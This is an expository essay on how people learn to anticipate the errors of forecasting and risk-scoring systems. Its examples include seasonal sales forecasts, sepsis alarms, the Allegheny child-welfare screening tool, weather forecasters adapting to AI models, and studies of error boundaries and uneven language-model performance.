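3. The forecast for week 23 includes the festival week that has just ended, so it will be too high.

She can also tell that the forecast for week 21 will be fine and that the error will return next year, when the forecast for week 22 will be 200 whether or not there is a festival that week. Under this recipe, a one-off rise in sales adds half its size to the forecast one week later and again one year later.

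The three errors are +100, −200 and +100, which add up to zero. A manager who checked only the monthly total would see 600 forecast sales and 600 actual sales, and would conclude that the system was accurate.

With experience alone, she would probably learn about the week-23 error first, because its cause is only a week old. The week-20 error's cause is a year old, and she gets only one chance a year to notice it. If she knows how the system is structured, she can recognize that error without the long wait.

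CAS could likewise predict a repeat of past events. If the police arrested a burglar responsible for a string of break-ins, the break-ins would stay in the 12-week count, and the estimate for those squares would tend to be too high. Evaluators of the system wanted the intelligence officers to adjust predictions for such local changes. To do that well, the officers needed to know how CAS made its predictions, and one of them asked the data scientists whether data from last week counted for more than data from a year ago. The data scientists gave the officers a list of the variables, but the list did not show which ones had mattered for a particular prediction.

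### A fixed threshold and a changing base rate

An alarm can become less trustworthy without any change in how it works. The alarm in the earlier example flags 80% of true cases and 5% of all others. Suppose it detects an illness that affects 10% of patients in winter and 1% in summer. For 1,000 patients in each season, the figures are:

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
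| Other cases flagged | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 14% |
| True cases missed | 20 | 2 |

In odds form, the calculation is:

odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets is 16 in both seasons, so a flag is equally strong evidence all year. In winter the odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 16 to 9. In summer they start at 1 to 99, so a flag raises them only to 16 to 99.

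Someone who starts work in January learns that most flags are right, and will trust them too much by July. In July six flags in seven are false, so someone who starts then learns to distrust them and may ignore real cases the following winter. The absence of a flag is more reliable in summer, because a patient without one is even less likely to be ill then than in winter.

This example assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, but they may change. Summer cases, for instance, could be milder and harder to detect.

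Real alarms often work at low base rates. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a newer version of the Epic alarm on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers chose, the alarm detected 62% of the sepsis cases and gave no alert in 87.6% of the stays without sepsis, but only 14.5% of its alerts were right. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 36% of its alerts would be right on a ward where 10% of patients had sepsis.

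The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to rank more than five million patients by their chance of a hospital stay or death within 90 days, and several of the agency's operations treat the top 10% as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of patients with these outcomes fell from 3.8% in 2017 to 3.0% in 2021. Because the cut-off is a rank, the system went on flagging a tenth of all patients. The share of flags that were right fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false positives rose by about 18,000.

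The drop in the base rate explains most of this decline. Even if the score had kept its original detection and false-alarm rates, the share of correct flags would still have fallen to about 14.9%. That may be why performance declined just as much when Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the model without the inputs they had linked to the decline.

A system can also keep ranking people well after its threshold goes out of date. *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* simulated how a COVID-19 risk model would have performed during the pandemic. Its ranking of patients held up moderately well. But at a fixed threshold, the share of flagged infections that led to hospitalization or death fell from 15–22% between October 2020 and mid-2021 to below 7% in the last six months of the data. The model would still have been useful for deciding whom to see first,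 but a doctor who read each flag as a one-in-five chance of serious illness would have greatly overestimated the risk in those last six months.

### Why not fix the model?

If a distortion is well known, it seems better for developers to remove it than for every user to remember it. Often they can. A shop can enter the date of the festival, and a hospital can raise the threshold for an alarm in summer. Finlayson and colleagues list remedies alongside the changes that doctors should report:

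| What has changed | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Season | The model relies too much or too little on seasonal trends in flu | Retrain it, or use different models at different times of year |
| How common a disease is | A chest X-ray model did badly at hospitals with different rates of pneumonia | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
| Patients' behaviour | A celebrity's diagnosis brings in people without symptoms | Retrain or redesign |
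| An unexpected event | Google Flu Trends missed swine flu | Depends on the cause; may include switching the model off for a time |

The guide recommends that doctors report a model that seems to predict too much or too little in a particular season or after an event, and that a hospital committee monitor the model and arrange the repair. The advice comes from people with experience of such systems, and the guide does not test whether doctors who follow it notice more errors.

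Developers train many AI weather models to produce a single forecast that minimises the expected squared error. That forecast is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a large chance of an ordinary warm day and a small chance of record heat, the average is only slightly warmer than the ordinary day, so these models tend to underestimate extremes.

Researchers who tested the models on record-breaking weather found that they did worse than a physics-based model. As *Beyond the record* (2026) recounts, they took this as a sign that AI models cannot extrapolate far beyond the few decades of weather they learn from. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the mildness comes from forecasting an average. They tested two newer AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, which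 produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. The comparison was with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, both in its raw form and after a standard statistical correction. These are the results for record heat over land in 2022:

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 |
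| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

In the last column, the newer AI systems score close to 1, which is a perfect score, so a forecaster who still expects AI models in general to underestimate heat records has an outdated mental model.

The raw ensemble predicted too few records, but after statistical correction it predicted too many. A forecaster who had learned to raise the raw probabilities, and did not know about the correction, would make the forecasts worse by continuing to raise them. Developers who fix a known error therefore need to tell the people who have been adjusting for it.

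Correcting these errors also takes time. Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high for two years, and the agency introduced the veterans' score in 2019 with a model trained on data from 2016. In the meantime, a user who knows about the distortion can allow for it, as demand planners adjust forecasts for a promotion. She is often also the one who tells the developers about it.

Some errors can't be fixed by changing the model, or aren't worth fixing that way. A festival that has happened only once gives a developer one data point for estimating its effect. The shop manager may also know that this year's festival is twice as long. A street closure next Tuesday may never enter any database, although everyone who works on the street has heard about it.

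### What users cannot foresee

The direction of an error is usually easier to predict than its size. The manager can expect sales of about 300 in festival week only because she remembers last year. If the festival were new, she would know that a forecast of 100 was too low but not whether to order stock for 150 or 500. Likewise, someone who noticed that Google Flu Trends was running high could not have told from this whether the next season's estimate would be 50% or 100% too high.

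Sometimes users can't predict even whether an event will lead to more alerts or fewer, because it has several effects at once. The pandemic brought patients with fevers into hospital and kept patients with routine operations out. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller hospitals varied much more. A nurse at a small hospital who had read about the increase elsewhere might have expected one that didn't happen there.

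The errors in the veterans' score were harder to predict. The combined rate of hospital stays and deaths fell, perhaps partly because people avoided hospitals. Anyone asked in early 2020 would probably have expected the pandemic to raise that rate and cause the score to flag too few people. The pandemic also doesn't easily explain the timing, because about two-thirds of the decline in correct flags had already appeared in the outcomes for the 90 days up to March 2020, when COVID-19 had barely reached most of the United States. A user watching for the effects of the pandemic would have started too late and looked for the wrong kind of error.

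When an event has no precedent, a user can at least recognise that the model has no data on anything similar. This gives her a reason to distrust the output, but it doesn't tell her whether the output is too high or too low. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was only partly unprecedented. The strain was new, but anyone who knew that Google Flu Trends partly tracked winter could have guessed that it would miss an outbreak at another time of year.

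## How practitioners learn a system through use

Users seldom get a full account of how a system works. Most of what they know about its errors comes from experience on the job, and how much they can learn that way depends on whether they later find out what happened. Weather forecasters find out almost every day, but child-welfare screeners rarely do.

### A score for child-welfare calls

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a teacher or neighbour who is worried about a child can call a hotline. A call screener notes the allegations, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation whenever the allegation meets its definition of abuse, so screeners and supervisors have discretion mainly over reports of neglect.

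Since August 2016, screeners and supervisors have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county still uses it, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page that was online in October 2026. The software produces the score in four steps:

1. It collects county records on everyone named in the report, including past reports, jail bookings and juvenile probation.
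2. For each child, a statistical model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates.
3. The software converts the estimate to a rank from 1 to 20. Each rank covers 5% of cases, so a child with a 20 is in the riskiest twentieth.
4. The screen shows only the highest score among the children.

A score of 18 or more triggers the "high-risk protocol" if a child under 16 lives in the household. The screener then sees a label instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default, which supervisors regularly do, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The screener sees a different label, advising against investigation, when no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven. In all other cases, the screener sees a number.

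### What the screeners worked out

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's office for about 37 hours. The tool was about five years old, but most of the workers knew very little about how it worked. They remembered some basic instruction in running it, but few could recall anyone telling them which factors it used, and one screener asked the interviewer what they were.

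Screeners had no training on the tool, so they taught themselves. While researching a family, they would guess the score before running the tool. Committing to a guess made surprising scores stand out, and in time their guesses were often accurate.

Screeners and supervisors also talked with each other about odd scores. Officially, one screener and one supervisor handled each case, but in the open office everyone could hear everyone else. One supervisor described puzzling with colleagues over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it.

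Some workers went further and tested how much one relative's records mattered by running the tool without that relative, then with them, and comparing the scores. This is the best of their methods for isolating a cause, but the display hides some changes in the score. The screen shows only the highest score among the children, so the number stays the same if the relative raises another child's score but not above the highest. A rise from 18 to 20 would also be hidden wherever the high-risk label replaces the number. Workers could vary little else without making the family's records less accurate.

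The results were sometimes baffling. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs, with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable.

Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' beliefs with what the county had published about the model:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeat referrals raise the score | They do |
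| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely true: infants, toddlers and preschoolers count for more than teenagers |
| More people on the report always raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raise it, but more children lower it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Juvenile probation does, but the model no longer uses welfare-benefit records |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model takes it into account |

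The last two mistakes may have come from outdated knowledge. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the original model used benefit records and ignored allegations, while the version introduced in November 2018 used allegations and ignored benefit records. Several of the workers had used the tool since its launch, and newer ones learned from colleagues. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference, then added two to an existing case and saw the score go up.

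The belief about children is also more reasonable than it looks, because workers see only the highest score. Suppose a report names one child, who scores 14, and the screener adds his sister. Adding her might lower his score to 13, but if she has a longer history and scores 17, the screen will show 17. By design, about 15% of children's scores are 18 or higher, yet in 2019 about 24% of reports met the criteria for the high-risk protocol. A likely reason is that a report with several children has several chances of a high score. So a worker who is wrong about the model's weights could still be right that the score on the screen tends to rise when children are added.

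Workers used these beliefs to judge particular scores. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who recognizes this from the calls can expect the score to be too high. The original tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the developers dropped that prediction, partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute. They kept past referrals as an input, so workers still had reason to be wary of high scores in these cases.

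In another case, a screener thought a high score came from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers overrode the score because they found no other sign of immediate danger. They also investigated a family with a low score because the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, who was missing from the tool's data. In both cases, the workers knew roughly what data the tool used, so they could tell which facts about the family to compare with the score.

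### Learning the score without learning the outcome

The guessing game taught workers to predict what the tool would show, but not to judge whether it was right. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that before the tool arrived, screeners did not learn what happened to families after they made a recommendation, and so had little opportunity to improve. The tool did not create an obvious source of feedback. Investigators work in separate regional offices and never see the score. They sometimes complained to one supervisor about investigations they considered unnecessary, but this feedback covered only families the county chose to investigate.

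Without seeing outcomes, workers judged the score against their own sense of whether a child was in danger now. The tool predicts whether the child will be removed from home over the next two years. One supervisor said it was easy to recognise a wrong score when a teenager scored high and the only complaint was truancy. But a teenager can be safe today and still be likely to enter foster care within two years, so the score the supervisor thought was wrong may have been a correct prediction of removal.

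Workers may still have been right not to defer to the prediction. One screener objected that the agency's involvement itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child. Others thought long-term risk was the wrong basis for deciding whether to investigate. These objections concern the tool's purpose, and knowing more about its inputs would not settle them.

### Why the county told workers so little

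The county deliberately withheld how the tool worked from workers because the people who designed and ran it feared that workers who understood it would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The risk was real, since screeners choose the allegation categories and can influence which relatives the tool considers. But most of the other inputs come from official records, and explaining how the tool uses those would have given workers little opportunity to cheat. The county had also published a full list of the variables and their weights online, where any screener could have found it.

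Secrecy did not clearly prevent manipulation either. One worker believed, correctly, that allegation types affected the score, and was reluctant "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise the score unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that secrecy achieved its goal, and found that it made workers distrustful and poorly equipped to use the tool. One screener compared relying on the tool to religious faith. Another said they would pay more attention to the score if they knew more about where it came from.

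The county provided a way to report surprising scores, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). This could have helped both sides learn, but workers said replies were rare and tended to explain why the score was right. Some gave up reporting, and workers said they also had fewer critical discussions about the tool among themselves.

Managers also reviewed how often workers overrode the high-risk protocol, and some workers said that, to avoid trouble, they followed scores they disagreed with. Recognising a probable error helps little if workers feel unable to act on it. In its 2024 summary, the department said it planned to teach new staff how the tool works and give screeners feedback on their overrides.

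Thirteen workers in one office cannot show how common any of this is, and the researchers did not check whether the scores that workers called wrong really were. (Screeners' decisions during a technical glitch in 2016–2017 provide a more direct test, discussed below.)

### Explaining away a score

Knowing a system's weaknesses can also give people an excuse to dismiss it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had recently introduced its own tool, which also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Teams that the county randomly assigned to see the scores looked at them only after an initial discussion.

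In a three-hour training session, these caseworkers were told that the score reflected a family's history and not the current report. Like their counterparts in Allegheny County, they guessed scores before looking at them, and expected a long history to produce a high score. They also assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score. Allegheny's tool does use jail records, but Douglas County's used no criminal-justice data on parents. The caseworkers could see court records themselves and seem to have assumed that the tool had them too.

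When the score agreed with their decision, caseworkers accepted it and moved on. When it disagreed, they looked for a flaw in the tool. Some of their reasons for doubting the score were good. One caseworker said that a child injured in a fight with her mother would have scored a 1 if the family had no history, because the tool did not take the injury into account. Others were guesses, such as that the tool put too much weight on alcohol.

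Caseworkers raised these flaws only when they disagreed with the score, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision. But if a low score means little for a family without a history, it means just as little when the team has already decided not to investigate. This selective questioning resembles the "knowledge shields" that people use to preserve a frame, except that some of the caseworkers' knowledge was correct.

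Only two decisions changed after a team saw the score, both towards investigating. The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions. If caseworkers and the tool had been responding to the same signs of risk, some association would be expected even if the caseworkers had ignored every score. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate association, but the teams seem to have based their decisions largely on things the tool did not measure.

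Caseworkers also dismissed scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", as though the scale ran from a definite no to a definite yes. Even a child with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance of removal, and for scores below 9 the chance was under 5%. The screen showed these percentages next to the score, but nobody discussed them. Allegheny's workers also had trouble with mid-range scores, and their screen showed no percentages.

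### A mental library of weather models

Weather forecasters also work with outputs they did not produce, but usually have several to choose from. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022. One said that experienced forecasters develop a "catalog or library in their mind" of which model does best in which kind of weather.

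The catalogue is mostly functional knowledge, and it lets forecasters correct a model's output in their heads. One forecaster favoured a model for its consistency, saying "I know its weaknesses." A consistent model can be more useful than one whose errors are smaller on average. If a model always forecasts temperatures 3 degrees too high, a forecaster can subtract 3 and be right. The forecaster can't make a similar correction to a model that is 2 degrees too high on some days and 2 too low on others, with no pattern.

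The forecasters disagreed about whether they also needed to know how a model works:

- One said that if a model performed well, they did not need to know what was in it.
- Another cared about its strengths and limitations, but not necessarily how its developers had built it.
- A third considered it essential to know how a model was put together, to understand why it gave a particular result.
- A fourth wanted to know this at first, but once they trusted the model they needed only its special sensitivities, such as to the dew point, a measure of moisture.

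The disagreement is partly about timing. In a survey before the interviews, all 16 participants rated knowing why a model works or fails as essential or useful while they were learning to use it. During a storm, they have no time to study how the model was built. One wanted this explanation in training before the storm season, not on the day of a storm.

Knowing how a system is built also helps users in ways that a record of its past performance does not. A forecaster who knows that a model is sensitive to the dew point can check the dew point before trusting the output. Another forecaster, puzzled by a predicted storm in an unexpected place, said that if they knew the inputs, they could check each one to find what had caused the prediction. A third said that knowing which measurements a product already combined would save them from checking those measurements again.

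Cains and colleagues also showed each forecaster one of two experimental AI products, for predicting either large hail or storm type. Developers had trained the storm-type product on output from one weather model and then applied it to another, and two of the nine forecasters who saw it trusted it less for that reason. One wanted training data from a longer period, to cover seasonal and climatic variation. Both concerns were about dataset shift, and the forecasters raised them before they had seen the product make a mistake.

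Explanations raised most forecasters' trust but did not replace experience. One forecaster raised their rating of the hail product from 2 to 8 out of 10 and still wanted to try it before trusting it further. Another said using a product once or twice was not enough. Cains and colleagues describe a gradual process in which forecasters first hear about a product, then explore it on past cases outside their shifts, and finally watch it in live conditions.

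These are forecasters' own accounts, and the study did not test whether their mental catalogues were accurate. Measurements of how much forecasters improve on automated forecasts, covered later, are better evidence of accuracy.

### Why the weather is easier to learn from

The forecasters' main advantage is feedback:

| | Weather forecaster | Child-welfare screener |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome | Hours or days | Up to two years |
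| Does the user normally find out? | Yes | No |
| Can the decision affect the outcome? | No | Yes, since an investigation can lead to removal |
| Other systems to compare | Several models for the same day | None in routine use |

The number of cases matters as well. Suppose a model's temperature forecasts are 2 degrees too high on average, and its daily errors typically vary by about 3 degrees around that average. After 36 days, the forecaster's estimate of the average error will usually be within about 1 degree of the truth, so the bias will be plain. (It takes somewhat longer if the errors on neighbouring days are related.)

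If a certain kind of family gets a score that implies a 35% chance of removal when the true chance is 20%, a screener who sees 20 such families should expect 4 removals instead of the 7 implied by the scores. That difference could easily be luck. The screener would need to see about 80 such families, with 16 removals instead of 28, before luck became an unlikely explanation. The screener would also have to recognise the families as similar, remember their scores and wait two years for each result.

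Forecasters also don't get the one-sided feedback that recruiters get. The forecast doesn't affect the weather, so a forecaster can check every model she looked at against what happened, including those she rejected. When a child-welfare screener recommends against investigating and nobody removes the child, the risk score may have been too high, or the child may have been in danger that nobody discovered.

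Severe storms are rare in any one place, so forecasters are slow to gain experience with the cases that matter most. They make up for this by studying past storms. One forecaster described doing small research projects on summer thunderstorms. A child-welfare agency could study old reports in the same way, since developers of risk scores already need records of how such cases turned out.

### Relearning for AI weather models

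Much of what forecasters learn about particular models stops being useful when the models change. In December 2025, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the National Weather Service, began running new global AI models alongside its physics-based ones. By December 2026, forecasters had seen how the new models performed in each season only once.

Forecasters have to learn where the new models are better and where they are worse, and a model can be better on one part of a forecast and worse on another. NOAA reported at the launch that its main AI model predicted tropical cyclone tracks better at longer range than its physics-based counterpart, but predicted intensity less well. A forecaster who learned to rely on the model for a storm's track would be wrong to trust it as much on wind speed.

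Forecasters also need new ways to reason about errors when they use AI models. They can ask which processes a physics-based model's equations represent badly, but with an AI model it makes more sense to ask which weather data its developers trained it on and what they trained it to produce. The answers differ between models, so forecasters cannot apply one correction for understated extremes to all of them.

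Many forecasters will have had to learn this with little prior knowledge of AI. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined the 16 interviews with 13 more, the last in July 2023. Some forecasters had formal training in AI, while others said they knew little about it. Most were open to using it, and some cared much more about how well a product's forecasts turned out than about how it worked.

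Comparing models is one of the forecasters' best habits, but it can miss errors that the models share. Wirz and colleagues note that AI models often still depend on physics-based systems to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, the starting point for every forecast. If an AI model and a physics-based model start from the same mistaken estimate, they can agree and both be wrong.

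## Which errors people can learn to predict

People can learn to predict a system's errors only if the errors have a pattern they can find, even if they get feedback as often as weather forecasters do. If the system fails on different kinds of cases each time, years of feedback will teach them little beyond its average accuracy.

### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define the error boundary formally. Let x be a case and h(x) the system's recommendation for it. The error boundary is a function f:

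f(x, h(x)) = true if h(x) is the correct action for x, otherwise false

The user's mental model of the error boundary is another function, m:

m(x′) = true if the user trusts the system on this case, otherwise false

A user and a decision-support system may have different information about the same case. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking his pills, which his electronic record does not show, while the system may have laboratory results that she has not read. When she misjudges whether the system is right, she either accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a correct one.

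The definition works for yes-or-no recommendations. For a sales forecast, someone first has to decide how close the number must be to count as right, and a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any single day.

Three properties affect how easily a user can learn an error boundary.

**Parsimony** means that a short rule can describe the system's errors. Suppose a system advises doctors on which patients need extra care after leaving hospital. The rule "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" has one clause with two conditions. If the system is also wrong for old patients with high blood pressure, the rule needs a second clause and is harder to discover.

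**Stochasticity** is the degree to which the system is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on cases of the same kind. The error boundary is not stochastic if the system is wrong for every young patient with low blood pressure and right for everyone else. It becomes more stochastic if the system gets a tenth of those young patients right. Bansal and colleagues give three possible causes of stochasticity: the developers chose a simpler model that is less accurate on some cases, the outcome is partly unpredictable, or the user can't see the feature that separates failures from successes.

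When a hidden feature causes the errors, more information can make them predictable. The shop manager, for example, could predict the errors after learning how the forecasts were made and when the festival would take place.

**Dimensionality** is the number of features that describe each case. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 two-condition rules for when the system errs, and ten features allow 180. After seeing one error, a user who knows that the rule has exactly two conditions still has 3 candidates with three features and 45 with ten.

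### A game with an unreliable assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested these properties in an online game set on an assembly line. In each round, a worker saw an object that an AI system called Marvin had labeled defective or not defective. She could accept the label or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The game then showed her the result. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and had to learn when Marvin failed.

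With these payoffs, accepting Marvin's answer is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If Marvin is right about exactly 80% of objects, a worker earns nothing on average whether she accepts every answer or computes every one herself. She can make money only by distinguishing the objects Marvin gets right from those it gets wrong.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game. On average, workers came closer to the best possible earnings as they played, though the path was not always smooth. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle:

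1. After a costly mistake, she began to override Marvin on small red circles.
2. She went on accepting its verdicts on small blue circles, lost money several times, and eventually began to override those too.
3. She then slipped and accepted a verdict on a small red circle.
4. After that she seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant, and she overrode Marvin on all small circles.

Her first rule was too narrow, but workers can also make a rule too broad. If they distrust Marvin on everything small, for example, they will also reject its correct verdicts on small squares.

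Workers earned more when one clause was enough to describe the errors than when two were needed. They generally earned less as the number of visible features increased. But with one clause and a fixed number of features, earnings rose with the number of conditions in that clause, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

To vary stochasticity, the researchers changed how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the rule and objects that did not. The payoffs imply the following average gains from accepting a verdict:

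| Error rate, objects that fit the rule | Error rate, other objects | Gain from accepting, objects that fit | Gain from accepting, other objects | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

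Workers could still learn the rule when Marvin was occasionally right about an object that fitted it, although more randomness made this harder. When Marvin also made errors outside the rule, they barely improved. The payoffs may be part of the reason. In the last version, even a worker who knew the rule perfectly gained only 1 cent on average by accepting, so she lost little by giving up and computing everything.

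The results probably make learning look easier than it is. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who were not trying, but this would also have excluded some who tried and failed to learn. Workers also got feedback in every round, unlike child-welfare screeners. In the review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) conclude that people develop richer mental models when they learn the consequences of relying on a system. They also caution that some laboratory tasks are simple enough to need little learning.

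*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When a better system makes users worse

An update can change which errors a system makes after users have learned to predict them. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, studied this on the same game platform by replacing the system after 75 rounds with one that failed on cases where users had learned to trust it. The teams then performed worse, according to Microsoft's account of the research, *Creating better AI partners*. This can happen even when the new version is more accurate.

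A made-up example with the game's payoffs shows how. In every 100 objects, Marvin is wrong about all 20 small circles and right about the other 80. A worker who has learned this overrides it on the circles and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The developers then release one of two updates, each of which is right about 90 objects in 100:

- Update A gets every small circle right but is wrong about 10 large red squares, which the old version got right.
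- Update B gets half of the small circles right. It is still wrong about the 10 red ones and makes no new errors.

| | Accuracy | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 320 cents | – |
| Update A | 90% | 120 cents | 360 cents |
| Update B | 90% | 320 cents | 360 cents |

With update A, the worker still overrides the system on all small circles, so she gains nothing from the improvement. She also accepts 10 wrong verdicts on red squares, and her earnings fall to 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents. If she needs 100 objects to relearn the boundary, she ends up 200 cents behind what she would have earned with the old version. After that, she earns 40 cents more per 100 objects than she would have with the old version, so she needs another 500 to catch up. If the developers release another such update before then, she may never benefit from the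 greater accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Update A scores 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and update B scores 100%. Developers can train a model to avoid new errors on previously correct cases, and Microsoft describes examples where this did not significantly reduce accuracy. Where it would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft recommends explaining to users how the model has changed.

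This complicates the advice to retrain a model when the season or the population changes. Retraining can remove an error that users already know how to handle and introduce one they don't expect. Users then have to relearn the system, as forecasters do with a new weather model. They may also keep outdated beliefs about it for years, as some of Allegheny County's screeners seem to have done.

### Complex systems with simple behaviour

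A short rule can describe the behaviour of a complicated system. A language model has billions of parameters, but most people could predict which posts it would label "about politics".

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions, and only then:

| Condition | Meaning | An algorithm that fails it |
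|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind | Ranks posts by commas as a share of punctuation |
| Compact | The behaviour fits together as a single idea | Puts well-written posts first if they have many likes, and badly written ones first if they have few |
| Aligned | The algorithm applies the idea as the person would | Ranks posts by likes, with random noise added |

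One study tested whether people find algorithms easier to predict when they meet three conditions, using 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants looked at a ranked feed without being told how the algorithm worked, practised predicting which of two posts it would rank higher, and then made more predictions without feedback. They averaged 85% accuracy for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest accuracy for any algorithm that met all three was 79.6%, and the highest for any other algorithm was 61.6%. Some of the predictable algorithms were complex, including one that used a language model to score how factual a post sounded.

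Participants mostly had difficulty working out the algorithm's rule. Only 133 described it closely or exactly, and 125 of them had an algorithm that met all three conditions. Those who described the rule exactly predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly.

The conditions overlap with the properties that Bansal and colleagues studied. A compact algorithm has a short rule, and noise makes an algorithm both stochastic and unaligned. Availability is the main addition. It matters because even a one-line rule doesn't help someone who never thinks of it. The claim about alignment is partly true by definition, because if an algorithm applies an idea differently from the person, her predictions will be wrong whenever the difference changes the output.

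Popowski and colleagues asked people to predict an algorithm's outputs, not its errors. Allegheny's screeners could often guess a family's score without knowing whether it was correct. To predict an error, a user also needs to know something about the right answer that the system does not take into account. Alignment may even make errors harder to notice, because a system that applies an idea exactly as its user does will also make the same mistakes.

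Errors caused by seasons and events often satisfy all three conditions. Users know when it is July, "too low when visitors are in town" is a single idea, and the date a user has in mind matches the calendar. Someone may still need to tell the user that the system ignores the season, but after that the rule is easy to apply.

### Why language models are harder

A risk score has a fixed list of inputs, but a language model used for decision support accepts any question in any wording, so a practically unlimited number of features might affect whether its answer is right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence and areas of high error that users cannot see at first. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The tool's value therefore depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas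 where it is reliable.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how uneven the performance of current models is. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four slightly different versions that test the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

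The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%.

Some drop is inevitable, because 16 tries offer more chances to fail than one. Its size shows what kind of pattern the failures have. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try, and three simple assumptions predict very different results for the 16 answers:

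| Assumption about failures | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| Every answer is an independent gamble | 49% |
| A model tends to fail the same question repeatedly, but this reveals nothing about the other versions | 77.4% |
| Whole families fail together | 93.8% |
| Actual result | 80.5% |

The actual result is close to the second assumption. Carbon often fails the same question again, so its errors are not purely random, but a failure on one question is little help in predicting how it will do on a very similar one. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, and the models answered the other three correctly every time.

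For a user, this is a difficult kind of error boundary. Parts of it are stable, but no short rule describes them. A doctor who gets a good answer about a drug and then rewords the question for another patient cannot assume that the second answer is as reliable. (The exam tests elementary skills, not medicine, so the size of the risk there may be different.)

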